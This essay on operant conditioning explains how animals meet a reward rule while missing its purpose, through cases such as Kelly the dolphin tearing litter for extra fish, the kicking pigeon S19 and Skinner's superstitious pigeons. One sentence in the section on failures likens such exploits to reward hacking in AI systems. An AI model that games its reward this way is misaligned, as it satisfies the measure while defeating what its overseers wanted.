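# Animals that subvert their trainers' reward contingencies, and what behaviorists learned

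## Reinforcement, contingencies and three ways they fail

Operant conditioning is learning in which the consequences of an act change how often an animal repeats it. Dog trainers use it when they reward a dog with biscuits, and psychologists have studied it for more than a century, mostly with rats, pigeons and a mechanical feeder. It usually works, but animals sometimes get the food in a way the trainer never intended. Some give up a well-learned act for one that brings them less food, and some learn to steer the behavior of the person who holds the food. Behaviorists, the psychologists who explain behavior by its relation to events around the animal, recorded these failures and ran experiments to explain them.

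Staddon's textbook chapter *Reward and Punishment* dates the modern study of reward to Edward Thorndike, who in the 1890s shut cats in boxes that opened when the cat clawed a loop or a bobbin. Thorndike timed the escapes, which grew faster, though irregularly, as useless acts such as scratching the walls and mewing dropped out. In the 1930s B. F. Skinner introduced a more convenient apparatus, a box with a lever.

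### One rat and one lever

An experimenter puts a hungry rat in a small box with a lever and a food tray on one wall. At first the lever does nothing, and the feeder drops a pellet now and then so that the rat gets used to eating there. Then the experimenter connects the lever so that each press delivers a pellet. In a 1938 record that Staddon reproduces, the first three presses came at the start of the session, after about an hour and after about 95 minutes. None of them led to more pressing, but after the fourth the rat pressed rapidly.

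The pellet is a reinforcer, an event that makes the behavior it follows more frequent. This definition looks circular because it identifies a reinforcer only by its effect. Behaviorists usually address this by requiring that whatever reinforces one response should also reinforce others. The rule that links the press to the pellet is called the contingency.

A switch under the lever registers a press whether the rat uses a paw, its nose or its rump, although an experimenter who writes "lever press" probably imagines a paw. All the acts that satisfy the contingency make up the response class, and the physical form of each act is its topography.

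Waiting an hour and a half for a fourth press is slow, and a rat might never perform a more elaborate act on its own. Trainers therefore use shaping, which means reinforcing closer and closer approximations to the behavior they want. Skinner's *How to Teach Animals* (1951) gave instructions for doing this at home, and according to *Training Petting Zoo Sheep to Act Like Petting Zoo Sheep* (2020), the word "shaping" first appeared there. To make a dog hold its head high, the trainer sights a line on the far wall, reinforces the dog whenever its head rises above that line, then picks a higher line. Skinner warned that delaying reinforcement by even one second spoils much of the effect, so he recommended a marker, which is a brief sound such as the click of a toy cricket. The trainer first pairs the sound with food, then makes it at the moment the animal does the right thing.

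A trainer does not have to reinforce every response. In *A Case History in Scientific Method* (1956), Skinner recalled making food pellets by hand and working out one Saturday that his supply would run out by Monday morning. He began reinforcing only one press a minute, and the rats went on pressing at a fairly steady rate. A schedule is a rule for which responses to reinforce. On a ratio schedule, reinforcement follows a number of responses; on an interval schedule, it follows the first response after some time has passed. The number or time can be fixed or vary around an average. Animals do not respond very efficiently on these schedules. Staddon notes that a pigeon may peck 30 or 40 times on a fixed interval of 60 seconds, though a single well-timed peck would produce the food.

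When the food stops altogether, responding declines, which is called extinction. Skinner got his first extinction curves by accident, when the feeder jammed. He initially treated the jams as a defect to repair, and later began disconnecting the feeder on purpose.

Animals also learn when a response will be reinforced. If pressing a lever produces food only while a lamp is lit, a rat learns to press mostly in the light. Skinner described a version in which a pigeon appears to read two printed cards, PECK and DON'T PECK, though it only needs to see some difference between them. Behavior analysts therefore describe an operant procedure by three terms: the situation, the response and the consequence. Lewon and Domjan (2026), in *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis*, trace this "three-term contingency" back to Thorndike's cats.

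### How strong is a contingency?

Food can follow a press without depending on it. To measure the dependence, psychologists subtract:

contingency strength = P(food given a response) − P(food given no response)

The difference, often written as ΔP, is also the standard measure in research on people, for instance in *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation* (2019).

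A 20-minute session can be divided into 1,200 one-second periods. If the rat presses in 400 of them and each of those presses has a 1-in-20 chance of producing a pellet, the rat can expect 20 pellets. With no food in the other 800 seconds, the strength of the contingency is 0.05 − 0 = 0.05. In a second version of the session, the chance of a pellet for each press stays the same, but the feeder also drops free pellets in seconds without a press.

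| Chance of free food in a second without a press | Pellets expected with 400 presses | Pellets expected with no presses | Contingency strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.05 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 100 | 120 | −0.05 |

A press is followed by food equally often in every row. But in the middle row the rat would get just as much food without pressing, and in the bottom row pressing reduces the food it gets. The middle row is a real procedure. *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure* (2016) describes giving rats a 0.05 chance of a pellet in each one-second period, whether or not they pressed.

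Animals respond to such changes. In *The Role of the Rat Medial Prefrontal Cortex in Adapting to Changes* (2012), rats without brain damage gradually stopped pressing when presses had no effect on food or prevented it. Mice in *Striatal Acetylcholine Dip-Rebound Is Induced by Direct-Pathway Neurons and Encode Action-Outcome Contingency* (2026) pressed less after eight days of randomly timed food. They visited the feeder as often as before, so loss of appetite does not explain the drop. However, pressing also no longer earned them any food, so it is hard to say how much the free food contributed. Staddon describes a clearer case, in which pigeons still earn half their food by pecking and get the other half free. The total amount of food hardly changes, but the pigeons usually peck more slowly.

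Cesarano (2026), in *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, offers an explanation for why free food weakens an act that is still rewarded, using models in which an animal learns from the difference between the reward it gets and the reward it expected. Free food raises the reward the animal expects just from being in the box. That expectation is subtracted from the value of every pellet that follows a press, and the remainder, averaged over rewarded and unrewarded presses, is proportional to ΔP. The result holds if free and earned food are alike and no separate signal marks the free food.

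The formula's values depend on how finely the experimenter divides time, and it fails at the very start of learning. *Reconceptualized Associative Learning* (2025) points out that after one pairing of a signal with food, the probability of food is 1 given the signal and 1 given the surroundings, so the subtraction gives zero, although animals can learn from a single pairing. The paper offers a measure from information theory instead. The subtraction is still good enough for deciding whether an act increases, reduces or doesn't affect an animal's food supply.

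### Food that does not depend on behavior

Ivan Pavlov sounded a tone and then put food powder in a dog's mouth, whatever the dog was doing. After some repetitions the dog salivated at the tone. Pavlovian conditioning differs from operant conditioning in that the reinforcer depends on a signal instead of a response. The contingency is therefore the probability of the reinforcer when the signal is present minus its probability when the signal is absent. Robert Rescorla showed that this difference matters in the 1960s, using rats that were pressing a lever for food. Some rats received shocks only during a signal, and others received shocks at random, with the signal on or off. Shocks occurred during the signal in both groups, but only the rats for which the signal predicted shock stopped pressing when it came on.

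The two procedures are easy to distinguish by definition but much harder to separate in a lever box. A rat that presses for food repeatedly sees the lever just before it eats, so the lever becomes a signal of food as well as a tool for getting it. Lewon and Domjan argue that nobody can design an operant procedure free of such pairings. They also review experiments in which a lever slid into the box shortly before each delivery of food. The rats came to lick and gnaw the lever, though touching it gained them nothing. A trainer who sees a rat mouthing a lever therefore cannot tell from the act alone whether reward for the act or the lever's pairing with food produced it.

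### What the trainer wants, what the trainer does, what the animal meets

Suppose a trainer wants a dog to clear the toys off a lawn. Clearing the lawn is the wanted behavior. The applied rule is that the trainer gives the dog a biscuit each time a toy lands in a crate. The dog experiences the actual relation between its acts and its biscuits, including the biscuit that came two seconds late, when the dog had already turned to look at the trainer's pocket.

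People often do not know what rule they are applying. Skinner's example was a busy mother who wants a quiet child but answers only loud requests. She reinforces volume, and as she gets used to each new level, she answers only the next one up. She is shaping louder requests as competently as the trainer shaped the movements of the dog's head.

The trainer's rule can also differ from the relation the animal experiences between its behavior and the reward. When Skinner's feeder jammed, the rule was still one pellet per press, but the rat received no pellets. On some schedules, the relation depends partly on how the animal behaves. For example, when food becomes available at irregular times, a larger share of a rat's presses produce food if it presses slowly.

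Part of this scheme is already in the literature. In *A Critical Review of the Support for Variability as an Operant Dimension*, Nergaard and Holth (2020) draw on the psychologist Charles Catania's distinction between the responses that satisfy a contingency and the responses it generates. When the two match, conditioning has succeeded in the technical sense, even if the trainer's goal, such as a lawn cleared of toys, has not been met.

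### The failures

Suppose the dog discovers that it can earn a biscuit each time it lifts a toy out of the crate and drops it back in. This is an exploit, meaning behavior that satisfies the contingency and earns as much or more reward but misses the contingency's purpose. Machine learning researchers call the counterpart in AI systems reward hacking. The fault lies in the mismatch between the rule the trainer applied and the behavior the trainer wanted, not in the dog's learning.

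A terrier might learn to carry toys to a crate for food and do it correctly for weeks, then begin to pause on the way and shake the toy as if killing a rat. As the pauses lengthen, it delivers fewer toys and earns less food. Keller and Marian Breland, who trained animals commercially, named this instinctive drift, the gradual replacement of a trained response by an instinctive one, even when the animal gets less food as a result. The reward rule may be exactly right in such a case, but the behavior that the contingency produces no longer satisfies it.

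Influence on the handler is a failure that works through the person giving the reward. A dog that seems to know which of two crates is correct may be going to whichever one the trainer glances at. The glance is a handler cue, an unintended signal from which the animal learns which response will be rewarded. A dog may also whine, and if the trainer gives the biscuit sooner to stop the noise, the dog soon controls the pace of the session by whining. Skinner reprinted a student cartoon in which a rat boasts that it has conditioned the experimenter to drop in food at every press, and he thought the cartoonist had a point. Because this failure is defined by working through the handler, regardless of how much food the animal gets, it can also be an exploit.

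Unwanted behavior can also come from accidental reinforcement, in which food strengthens an act that happened to come before it. If a feeder on a timer delivers grain while a bird is turning its head, the bird may turn its head again and be doing so when the next grain comes. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) quote this as Skinner's explanation of the odd rituals his pigeons developed. The head-turning gains the bird nothing because its contingency strength is zero.

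A trainer can tell an exploit from drift by comparing the food the animal gets with what the intended act would have earned in the same time under the same rule. If carrying toys in from the lawn earns 12 biscuits in ten minutes, the dog that keeps dropping one toy back into the crate might earn 30, which indicates an exploit, and the terrier might earn 4, which suggests drift. The benchmark should be what that animal earned when it did the task properly, because even well-trained animals fall short of the theoretical maximum, as the pigeon's wasted pecks suggest. A shortfall alone doesn't establish drift, since the terrier might be full or tired, or might never have learned the task. Diagnosing drift also requires a record showing that the animal once performed the trained act properly and that an instinctive act gradually replaced it while the animal could still earn food.

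The two cases need different remedies. A trainer can stop the dog's trick by giving rewards only for toys that come from the lawn. The terrier already loses biscuits whenever it shakes a toy, and this has not stopped it, so a stricter rule would only make it lose more biscuits.

None of this requires the animal to intend anything. "Subverts" describes the result from the trainer's point of view, in which the trainer gave out food without achieving its purpose. Skinner expressed the behaviorist's view of such failures through a character in his novel *Walden Two*, who remembers wanting to shout at his experimental animals to behave as they ought. The character eventually realized that "the subjects were always right" and that he had made a bad prediction.

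## Animals that met the rule and missed its purpose

Kelly, a bottlenose dolphin, spent more than 20 years at Marine Life Oceanarium in Gulfport, Mississippi, where visitors dropped batteries, cameras and pacifiers into the pool. The trainers taught the dolphins to bring up such objects in exchange for fish. Tim Hoffland, who became the park's director of training in 1991, told Rose Eveleth for *Kelly, the Sassy Dolphin* (2018) that Kelly got the same amount of fish for a big piece of trash as for a small one. When she found something and no trainer was around, she put it under a rock. Whenever she saw the trainers, she brought them small pieces. The staff noticed that the other dolphins scouted around the pool for litter while Kelly often swam straight to the bottom. They learned why when they drained the pool to replace some glass and found a pile of garbage under the rocks.

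### Ten fish for one sheet

The trainers paid per item. If an item earns one fish, a whole sheet of paper earns one and the same sheet in ten pieces earns ten, though the pool loses one sheet either way. Time matters too, because a dolphin has to find litter before it can deliver any. Suppose that Kelly needs four minutes to find a new sheet and half a minute to carry each piece from the rock to a trainer (both times are invented). If she divides every sheet into n pieces, a sheet takes her 4 + n/2 minutes and earns n fish, so

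fish per hour = 60n / (4 + n/2)

| Pieces per sheet | Fish per hour | Sheets cleared per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| 2 | 24 | 12 |
| 10 | 66.7 | 6.7 |
| 40 | 100 | 2.5 |

If Kelly tears each sheet into ten pieces, she earns five times as many fish as she would by handing in whole sheets, but she clears half as much litter. As the pieces get smaller, her rate approaches 120 fish an hour and the amount of litter she clears approaches zero. A trainer who counted the items in the bucket would conclude that the scheme was working better.

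Storing litter works differently, because an object kept under a rock all afternoon still earns only one fish. Storing it only keeps it available until a trainer is there to reward the dolphin, and stops other dolphins from handing it in first. But it defeats the trainers' purpose, because the litter stays in the water in the meantime.

### Which details have a witness

The best-known version comes from a 2003 Guardian article, which the boating magazine Soundings summarized. In it, Kelly hides paper under a rock, tears off a piece when a trainer passes, collects her fish and goes back for the next piece. The Guardian also reported that she used fish to bait gulls and that calves took up the practice. Soundings names no witness for the torn paper. Eveleth quotes Hoffland as saying that Kelly had a stash and dived directly to it, but the small pieces appear only in Eveleth's own narration,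 which doesn't make clear whether Kelly tore them or picked them out of the pile. Hoffland was also recalling events from at least 12 years earlier, because Kelly left Mississippi in January 2006.

*Are Animals Capable of Deception or Empathy?* (Kuczaj, Tranel and colleagues, 2001) gives an earlier, first-hand account of an adult female named Kelly at an unnamed park. She is almost certainly the same animal, since Stan Kuczaj worked in Mississippi and later wrote about the Gulfport dolphins. Before each show, the trainers gave the dolphins fish for clearing objects from the pool. After the others had finished, Kelly sometimes left to "search" again and came back with beads, paper or sunglasses that she had kept under a drain cover. At other times she held a miniature basketball under a pectoral fin until the other dolphins had returned to the dock, then presented it, usually for the last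 fish of the round.

The hiding place is a drain cover in one account and a rock in the other. In Hoffland's account, Kelly stores things because no trainer is there, while in the researchers' account she brings things out once the competition has stopped looking. She may well have done both. In the 2001 article, the torn-paper story is about another female, who is not named, and it comes from a colleague named Turner. This dolphin brought him a scrap of paper for a fish, then a second, then a third, and he became suspicious. A search turned up a large paper bag in a grate at the bottom of the pool. When the trainer signaled her to fetch the bag, she brought all that was left of it at once.

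A third dolphin did much the same in California. Futility Closet's *Tursiops Economicus* (2022) retells the case from *The Dolphin in the Mirror*, a 2011 book by the psychologist Diana Reiss. In the summer of 1978, the trainer Jim Mullen was giving the dolphins at Marine World in Redwood City a fish for each piece of litter they brought him. One of them, Spock, kept bringing pieces of brown paper. Mullen's assistant looked through the pool windows and saw Spock tearing them from a bag lodged behind an inlet pipe. Once, the whole bag came loose, and Spock pushed it back behind the pipe, tore off a small piece and delivered that.

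Named witnesses therefore reported that Spock and Turner's dolphin tore paper, but none reported it of Kelly. Somebody may have attributed another dolphin's trick to Kelly because she was already famous for her stash. It is also quite possible that several dolphins discovered the trick separately, since the bag was stuck in both witnessed cases, and a dolphin that tugs at a stuck paper bag will often tear off a scrap.

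The gulls are the weakest part of Kelly's story. Other captive animals do bait gulls. Mongabay's *Whale uses fish as bait to catch seagulls then shares strategy* (2005) reports that Michael Noonan watched a young killer whale at Marineland spit regurgitated fish onto the surface, sink and wait, then surge up at any gull that landed. Within a few months the whale's younger half brother was doing the same, and eventually five whales were. Milius's *Getting the Gull* adds that one adult male collected fish from the pool's drain for bait. These reports make it plausible that a dolphin could do it too, but they aren't evidence that Kelly did. *Can Dolphins Plan their Behavior?* (Kuczaj, Xitco and Gory, 2010) lists gull-baiting killer whales among the captive animals that seem to plan, but it doesn't mention Kelly, who would have been an obvious example because Kuczaj had studied her.

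If calves did pick up the practice, they could have learned it without being taught. Dolphin calves learn by watching others, and Kuczaj, Yeater and Highfill (2012) conclude in *How Selective is Social Learning in Dolphins?* that calves are selective about whom they watch and copy. Calling it teaching would require evidence that the older animal changed its behavior for the calf's benefit, and the published accounts of Kelly contain none.

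### Planning or reinforcement history

Eveleth describes a flattering interpretation in which Kelly planned, passed up a reward now for a larger one later, and suspected that she should hide the scheme from trainers and pool mates. Ted Turner, who may be the colleague with the paper bag, disagrees. He is vice president of Dolphin Cay at the Atlantis resort in the Bahamas, which acquired Kelly after Hurricane Katrina destroyed Marine Life. He holds that an animal does something because doing it was reinforced in the past, and that what people take for Kelly's personality is "a manifestation of that reinforcement history." He says the same is true of a pigeon or a person with a PhD. It remains to be seen whether this general principle can explain each thing people say Kelly did.

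Reinforcement easily explains the tearing, without assuming that the dolphin understands why it works. When the dolphin tears off a scrap of paper and brings it to the trainer, it immediately gets a fish. Most of the paper stays in place, so the dolphin can return for another scrap and another fish. Bringing up the whole sheet would earn the same single fish and leave nothing to collect there on the next visit. Over a few days, tearing off pieces earns many more fish than bringing up whole sheets.

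Spock's pushing the bag back, which the assistant saw once, is harder to explain this way. It convinced Mullen that Spock knew what he was doing. Reiss thought it looked deliberate, though she called it "a tough call" whether to speak of deliberate deception. But without hands, Spock could tear a wedged bag much more easily than a loose one. He could have learned this before anyone was watching, since the assistant went to the window only after Mullen had handed over several fish.

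Storing litter is a problem for Turner. A dolphin that tucks a shoe under a rock gets no fish at the time and may wait hours for one, whereas Skinner thought that even a second's delay made a reward less effective. One possible explanation is that the litter itself had become rewarding. Kuczaj and Xitco (2002), in *It Takes More Than Fish*, review experiments from the 1930s in which chimpanzees earned tokens that they could exchange for food. The chimpanzees worked as readily for tokens as for food, even when they had to wait before exchanging them. Litter is a token in this sense once a dolphin has exchanged it for fish many times, and the dolphin might come to keep it for the same reason.

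Kelly may also have started storing objects under the drain cover for a simpler reason. Dolphins play with objects and push them into odd places. Suppose one of her toys ended up under the cover, out of reach of the general collection, and she later found it and traded it for a fish. The fish would promptly reinforce looking there. This explains less well why she put the next object there, but a dolphin that often visits the same spot with something in its mouth will sometimes leave things behind.

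The case that Kelly was hiding objects from the other dolphins rests on her timing. Kuczaj and colleagues saw her put objects in her store only when no other dolphin was close by, and take them out only when trainers were keeping the others busy. They considered this consistent with deception but noted that the other dolphins never showed aggression when Kelly traded an object, so she had no obvious need to hide anything. She might also have been protecting her toys, or the timing might have been coincidence. Testing for concealment would require a count of how often she passed the store with other dolphins nearby and left it alone, which the paper doesn't give. The store's being out of sight is weak evidence that she was hiding it from the trainers, because a rock or a drain cover also stops objects from drifting away. The later section on animals that read their handlers covers experiments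 on whether animals take account of being watched.

Baiting demands the most of the animal, which has to give up a fish it already has, but trial and error can still produce it. Kuczaj, Xitco and Gory report that some killer whales that had watched another whale catch gulls learned to do it through many clumsy attempts of their own, while others succeeded much sooner and seemed to be planning. Trial and error could work if floating fish attracts gulls whether or not the whale intends it to, because the whale's lunge is then soon rewarded with a gull. Whales in the same kind of pool apparently came to the same behavior in two different ways, so observers should be cautious about inferring how an animal learned a behavior from the behavior alone.

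The same researchers tested whether dolphins can plan, using two males in a large aquarium at Epcot in Florida. The dolphins had watched human divers release a fish by dropping four weights into an apparatus, one weight per trip. When the researchers moved the weights far enough away that carrying them one at a time took much more effort, each dolphin soon began to carry several at once, which it had neither seen nor done before. In another task, the dolphin had a single weight and three boxes, each of which gave a fish when the weight was dropped in. Two boxes let the weight fall through to the floor, where the dolphin could pick it up again, and the third kept it. The dolphin got one fish in all if it used the box that kept the weight first, two if it used that box second and three if it used it last. Both dolphins quickly learned to leave it until last.

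The researchers count both results as planning. The result with the boxes is less persuasive, because an animal could learn the best order by ordinary reinforcement from the rewards of one, two and three fish. Carrying several weights is better evidence, since no one had ever rewarded it. It shows that dolphins can plan, which removes one objection to the view that Kelly did, but it cannot show that she planned when she handed in litter. The researchers say that judging such cases requires the history of the animal's attempts, and no one was recording when Kelly handed in her first scrap.

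No one knows whether the scheme made Kelly better fed, either. Most marine mammals in captivity get their full daily allotment of fish whatever they do in training, according to Kuczaj and Xitco. If Marine Life did the same and counted the litter fish toward the allotment, Kelly got her food sooner but no more of it. Kuczaj and Xitco doubt that fish matter as much to these animals as trainers believe. They cite a young killer whale that learned its routines over six months with rubbing, toys and trainers' company as its only rewards. Kelly may have been collecting attention along with the fish, and if so, she still gained by bringing more pieces of litter, because each piece earned her another visit.

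On balance, reinforcement history is enough to explain the tearing and could plausibly explain the storing, though planning remains possible for both. The baiting doesn't need an explanation until a witness confirms it. A trainer can act without settling these questions, because a rule that rewards each piece encourages tearing whether the animal calculates or repeats what worked before. Turner's dolphin gave up her bag as soon as the trainer asked for all of it. Trainers could also reward the change in the state of the pool instead of each item, an approach that experiments with artificial agents have tried.

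### The pigeon that kicked

In 1974 the psychologists Pliskoff and Gollub published a short article about two pigeons, S19 and S20, one of which seemed to break the laws of behavior. *Forgotten History of Behavior Science (#2)*, a post on the Association for Behavior Analysis International's blog, retells the story with the original records and a photograph. Each bird worked in a chamber with a key, a small disc on the wall that closed a switch when struck. At first every closure of the switch produced food. Both birds took a while to make their first response. In the second session S20's response rate rose sharply, as expected from theory and long experience, but S19's did not change.

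The experimenters gave S19 two more sessions on the same schedule, with no result, and then moved the bird to a variable-interval schedule. Intermittent schedules usually raise response rates, but neither the new schedule nor a bigger helping of food had much effect. Pliskoff and Gollub talked about S19 to anyone who would listen, and joked that the bird had its own behavioral laws.

Eventually someone on the team looked into the chamber and found S19 striking the key with its foot instead of pecking it. The bird stood at the back, then leapt into the air and kicked, with its wings fluttering and its head bent to clear the ceiling. Many of the kicks missed. The recorder had logged the hits accurately, but the experimenters had read them as slow pecks.

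A flying kick counted as a response because it closed the switch, and each hit earned the same reward as a peck. But kicking was slow, because the bird had to fly across the chamber, land and start again. So while every response was rewarded, S19 must have eaten less per minute than S20. The loss would have been smaller on the variable-interval schedule, because food stays available until the next response and a slow bird misses little of it.

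Kelly's trick multiplied her fish, if the story is accurate, but S19's kick earned no extra food and probably lost the bird some under the first schedule. That makes it a poor example of an exploit as defined here. It isn't instinctive drift either, because S19 had never pecked the key properly and so had no trained peck to lose. The bird learned an odd way of getting food and kept using it. According to the ABAI post, the kick earned food often enough to displace the alternatives, and a bird that never pecks the key never learns that pecking is quicker. The kick still defeated the experimenters' purpose, which was to measure pecking.

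Judged by totals alone, the two cases also look like opposites, since Spock aroused suspicion by being too diligent and S19 by being too slow. In each case, the explanation came from someone going to look at the animal. The evidence for S19 is much better than the evidence for Kelly, because two investigators published it with the bird's response records and a photograph of a kick. But it comes from only one bird, and according to a guess in the ABAI post, 999 pigeons in 1,000 would have pecked.

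The same author once ran an experiment in which people pressed four large buttons on a console. One participant worked rather slowly and surprisingly noisily. When she quit because of elbow pain, the author learned that she had been crouching over the console and jamming the buttons down with her right elbow. Asked why, she replied, "You never told me to use my hands."

### Tricked feeders and false tokens

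A switch responds the same way to a foot and a beak, and a trainer handing out fish can make similar mistakes. Kuczaj and colleagues describe a facility where four dolphins each had a station at which to collect their fish after performing. Occasionally a dolphin that hadn't performed surfaced at the performer's station a few seconds before the performer arrived, and sometimes it got the fish. All four dolphins did this, more often when a novice trainer was at the station, and always after the performer had finished its act but before it had eaten. At a second facility, a two-year-old calf tried the same thing, but only when the trainer was working with another calf of about its size.

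This is a full exploit, because the trainers meant to feed the dolphin that had performed but fed whichever dolphin came up in the right place at the right moment. A dolphin could learn to tell novice trainers from experienced ones without understanding what trainers think. A new trainer could serve as a signal, like the lamp that shows a rat when pressing a lever will produce food. Reward also explains the timing, since surfacing too early or too late never produced a fish. The case is better supported than most stories about clever dolphins because the researchers were reporting their own observations, although they published no figures for how often the impostors tried or succeeded.

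Hal Markowitz's 1982 book on behavioral enrichment in zoos describes a captive male orangutan that had got hold of a piece of wire and was chewing it. The keepers, worried for his health, offered him food to give it up, but they gave him the food first and he kept the wire. Each offer depended on his still having the wire, so the keepers were in effect rewarding him for holding on to it. In the end, a female took food the keepers had given her, traded it to the male for the wire, and handed the wire over.

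Rewarding the return of an object can also encourage theft. *Acquisition of object-robbing and object/food-bartering behaviours* describes free-ranging long-tailed macaques that steal objects and barter them for food. When a person trades a piece of fruit for a stolen pair of glasses, the fruit rewards the monkey for the theft as well as the return.

The macaque study treats the stolen objects as tokens, which have no value of their own but can be exchanged for something the animal wants. This raises the question of whether an animal would try to pass a false token. In the classic chimpanzee experiments, people supplied the false tokens and the apes learned to recognize them. An article in Natural History describes apes that bought grapes from a vending machine, the "Chimp-O-Mat," with white poker chips. One six-year-old, Moos, watched an experimenter insert a single chip, then picked another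 off the floor and did the same. Within a few days even the slowest of the chimpanzees could tell good chips from "counterfeit" ones. Kuczaj and Xitco note that chimpanzees housed together did beg for tokens and also stole them, and stealing works because the machine rewards whoever inserts a chip, regardless of who earned it.

Lyn Miles (1993), in *Language and the Orang-utan*, describes raising the orangutan Chantek from the age of nine months at the University of Tennessee at Chattanooga, where he learned about 150 signs based on American Sign Language. One was "dirty," which got him taken to the toilet. Chantek learned to sign it when he wanted to get into the bathroom and play with the washing machine, the dryer and the soap. He is also the ape that people usually credit with forgery. His caregivers paid him for chores in steel washers, and he is said to have made counterfeits, but that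 story is an anecdote and less well documented than his use of "dirty."

Miles's team caught Chantek in some deception about three times a week. Miles regards lying as a sign of linguistic ability because she thinks a liar has to see events from the other person's perspective. The bathroom case can be explained without that ability. Signing "dirty" got him into a room with things he liked, so reinforcement alone could have spread the sign from one use to the other. Another of her examples fits her interpretation better. Chantek stole a pencil eraser, opened his mouth as if to show that he had swallowed it and signed "food-eat," while he kept the eraser in his cheek. It later turned up in his bedroom, where he often hid objects. But if people had often searched him for stolen objects, he may have learned that opening his mouth ended the search. Miles had raised and loved Chantek, and her examples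 are caregivers' observations, without a controlled comparison.

Chantek's caregivers were also in a worse position than Kelly's trainers, who could have stopped rewarding scraps without risk to the pool. A false "dirty" looked exactly like a true one, so a caregiver who ignored the sign to discourage play would eventually have had to clean the floor.

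## Behavior rewarded by accident

Kelly's scraps of paper and Chantek's false signs produced their rewards, but in accidental reinforcement, food follows an act that did nothing to produce it. Skinner argued in *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948) that the food strengthens the act anyway, because conditioning depends only on the order of the act and the food and how close together they occur.

Suppose a timed feeder gives a hungry pigeon grain every 15 seconds, whatever the bird does. Psychologists call this a response-independent schedule. If the bird spends 5% of its time turning its head to the left (the percentages here are invented), it will be doing so at about 12 of the 240 deliveries in an hour. If those 12 deliveries make it turn its head more, until it does so 20% of the time, about 48 of the next hour's deliveries will coincide with a turn and strengthen the habit further. Many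 turns are not followed by grain, which weakens the habit, but Skinner thought the strengthening would outweigh the weakening if the deliveries came close enough together.

### Skinner's eight pigeons

Skinner reduced his pigeons to 75% of their well-fed weight and put each one in a cage for a few minutes a day. A clock swung a food hopper into reach for five seconds at a time, typically every 15 seconds. Six of the eight birds developed responses so distinct that two observers could agree perfectly on the count. One bird turned counterclockwise two or three times between feedings. One kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage, and another tossed its head as if lifting a bar. Two swung their heads and bodies like pendulums, and the sixth made pecking movements toward the floor without touching it. None of these behaviors had been noticeable before the regular feedings began.

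Skinner found that an interval of 15 seconds between meals was very effective and a minute much less so, and he gave two explanations. Two seconds after a meal, a pigeon is nearly always close to the hopper, but after ten seconds it could be anywhere in the cage doing anything. A quick second meal is therefore more likely to arrive while the bird is repeating the same behavior. A long wait also leaves time for many unrewarded repetitions, which undo the effect of the last meal.

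Skinner followed one bird for many hours with a minute between feedings. Its response began as a sharp movement of the head to the left and grew into a hop from the right foot to the left. When Skinner switched off the feeder, the bird hopped more than 10,000 times before it nearly stopped. It started hopping again when the feedings resumed. After a second extinction, it began walking around the cage instead and never returned to hopping. Chance could explain the change, but the hop's return after the first extinction is a reason not to rely heavily on that explanation.

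Skinner's paper reports few measurements. Steele (2019) notes in *Superstition Experiment (Staddon and Simmelhag 1971)* that Skinner didn't report the number of sessions or how closely each response preceded the food. Ingvarsson and Fernandez (2022) point out in *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules* that the only quantitative record came from the hopping bird. Other laboratories soon saw similar rituals, but Skinner's explanation seemed so plausible that for years hardly anyone examined it.

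### Watching the whole interval

In 1971 Staddon and Simmelhag published a much more detailed study. Four of their six pigeons got two seconds of access to grain regardless of what they did, every 12 seconds in some sessions and at irregular intervals averaging eight seconds in others. Simmelhag watched the birds and pressed buttons to record which of 16 behaviors they were performing at each moment.

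The birds' behavior settled into two parts. Soon after eating, they pecked at the floor, made quarter turns, flapped their wings, sidestepped along the wall or wandered around with their beaks against the ceiling. These early acts differed from bird to bird, but each bird performed its own in a fixed order, though it might skip one. Later in the interval, the birds behaved much more alike. All four ended up pecking at the wall that held the feeder. When food came every 12 seconds, they usually began pecking there six to eight seconds after a meal and continued until the next one.

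Skinner's account has trouble explaining both the early acts and the late pecking. The early acts rarely came just before food, so accidental reinforcement couldn't easily have strengthened them. The late pecking is a bigger problem because it replaced an act that, by Skinner's reasoning, should have become stronger. In the first sessions, three of the four birds spent most of their time with their heads in the feeder opening, which was also the act that most often came right before the grain. Yet it dropped out abruptly. By Steele's account, one inexperienced pigeon, Bird 49, had its head in the feeder for over 90% of the last two seconds before food during its first seven sessions. In the eighth session it switched to pecking the wall, which it had not done in any earlier session.

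The irregular schedule happened to include no intervals between 13 and 21 seconds, so food never came that long after the previous meal. One bird's behavior followed the chance of food at each moment. When a wait ran past 13 seconds, the bird pecked less and briefly returned to the quarter turns it normally made just after eating.

Staddon and Simmelhag compared the late pecking to Pavlov's experiments. Pigeons peck at grain, and once the time since the last meal signals that grain is coming, they start pecking before it arrives. But Staddon and Simmelhag did not think this explained every case. One of their own birds kept its head in the feeder for many sessions before its behavior changed, and people in other laboratories had seen other rituals last a long time. Staddon and Simmelhag also suspected that Skinner had sometimes been describing the acts that occur early in the wait for food,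 which can be much more eye-catching than pecking a wall.

The similarity between birds proved more general than the pecking. Timberlake and Lucas (1985), in *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior*, fed pigeons every 15 seconds in a larger chamber. In their first experiment, the four birds behaved almost identically, but none pecked the feeder wall. They circled away after eating, then came back and stepped from side to side along the wall, bobbing their heads and bumping it with their breasts. Two of four birds kept on the schedule for 50 sessions did peck, as did one of four birds from another strain.

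Timberlake and Lucas then tested the role of chance more directly. They spent three days training two pigeons to peck the wall for food and two to turn in circles, before making the food free. If accidental reinforcement worked as Skinner described, the trained acts should have had a large advantage, since the birds were already doing them when food came. But both acts faded quickly, and the usual stepping and bobbing replaced them. In another experiment, four birds went 12 sessions without food, until they stood motionless nearly all the time. When the free food returned, they resumed the same behavior at the wall, whereas Skinner's bird had picked up a new ritual.

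They proposed that frequent food sets off a pigeon's natural ways of looking for more. When they moved the feeder to the middle of the floor, two of four birds circled it with their heads down, as pigeons do when searching the ground for grain. The other two still spent time bobbing at a wall, and the researchers admitted they didn't know what the bobbing was for.

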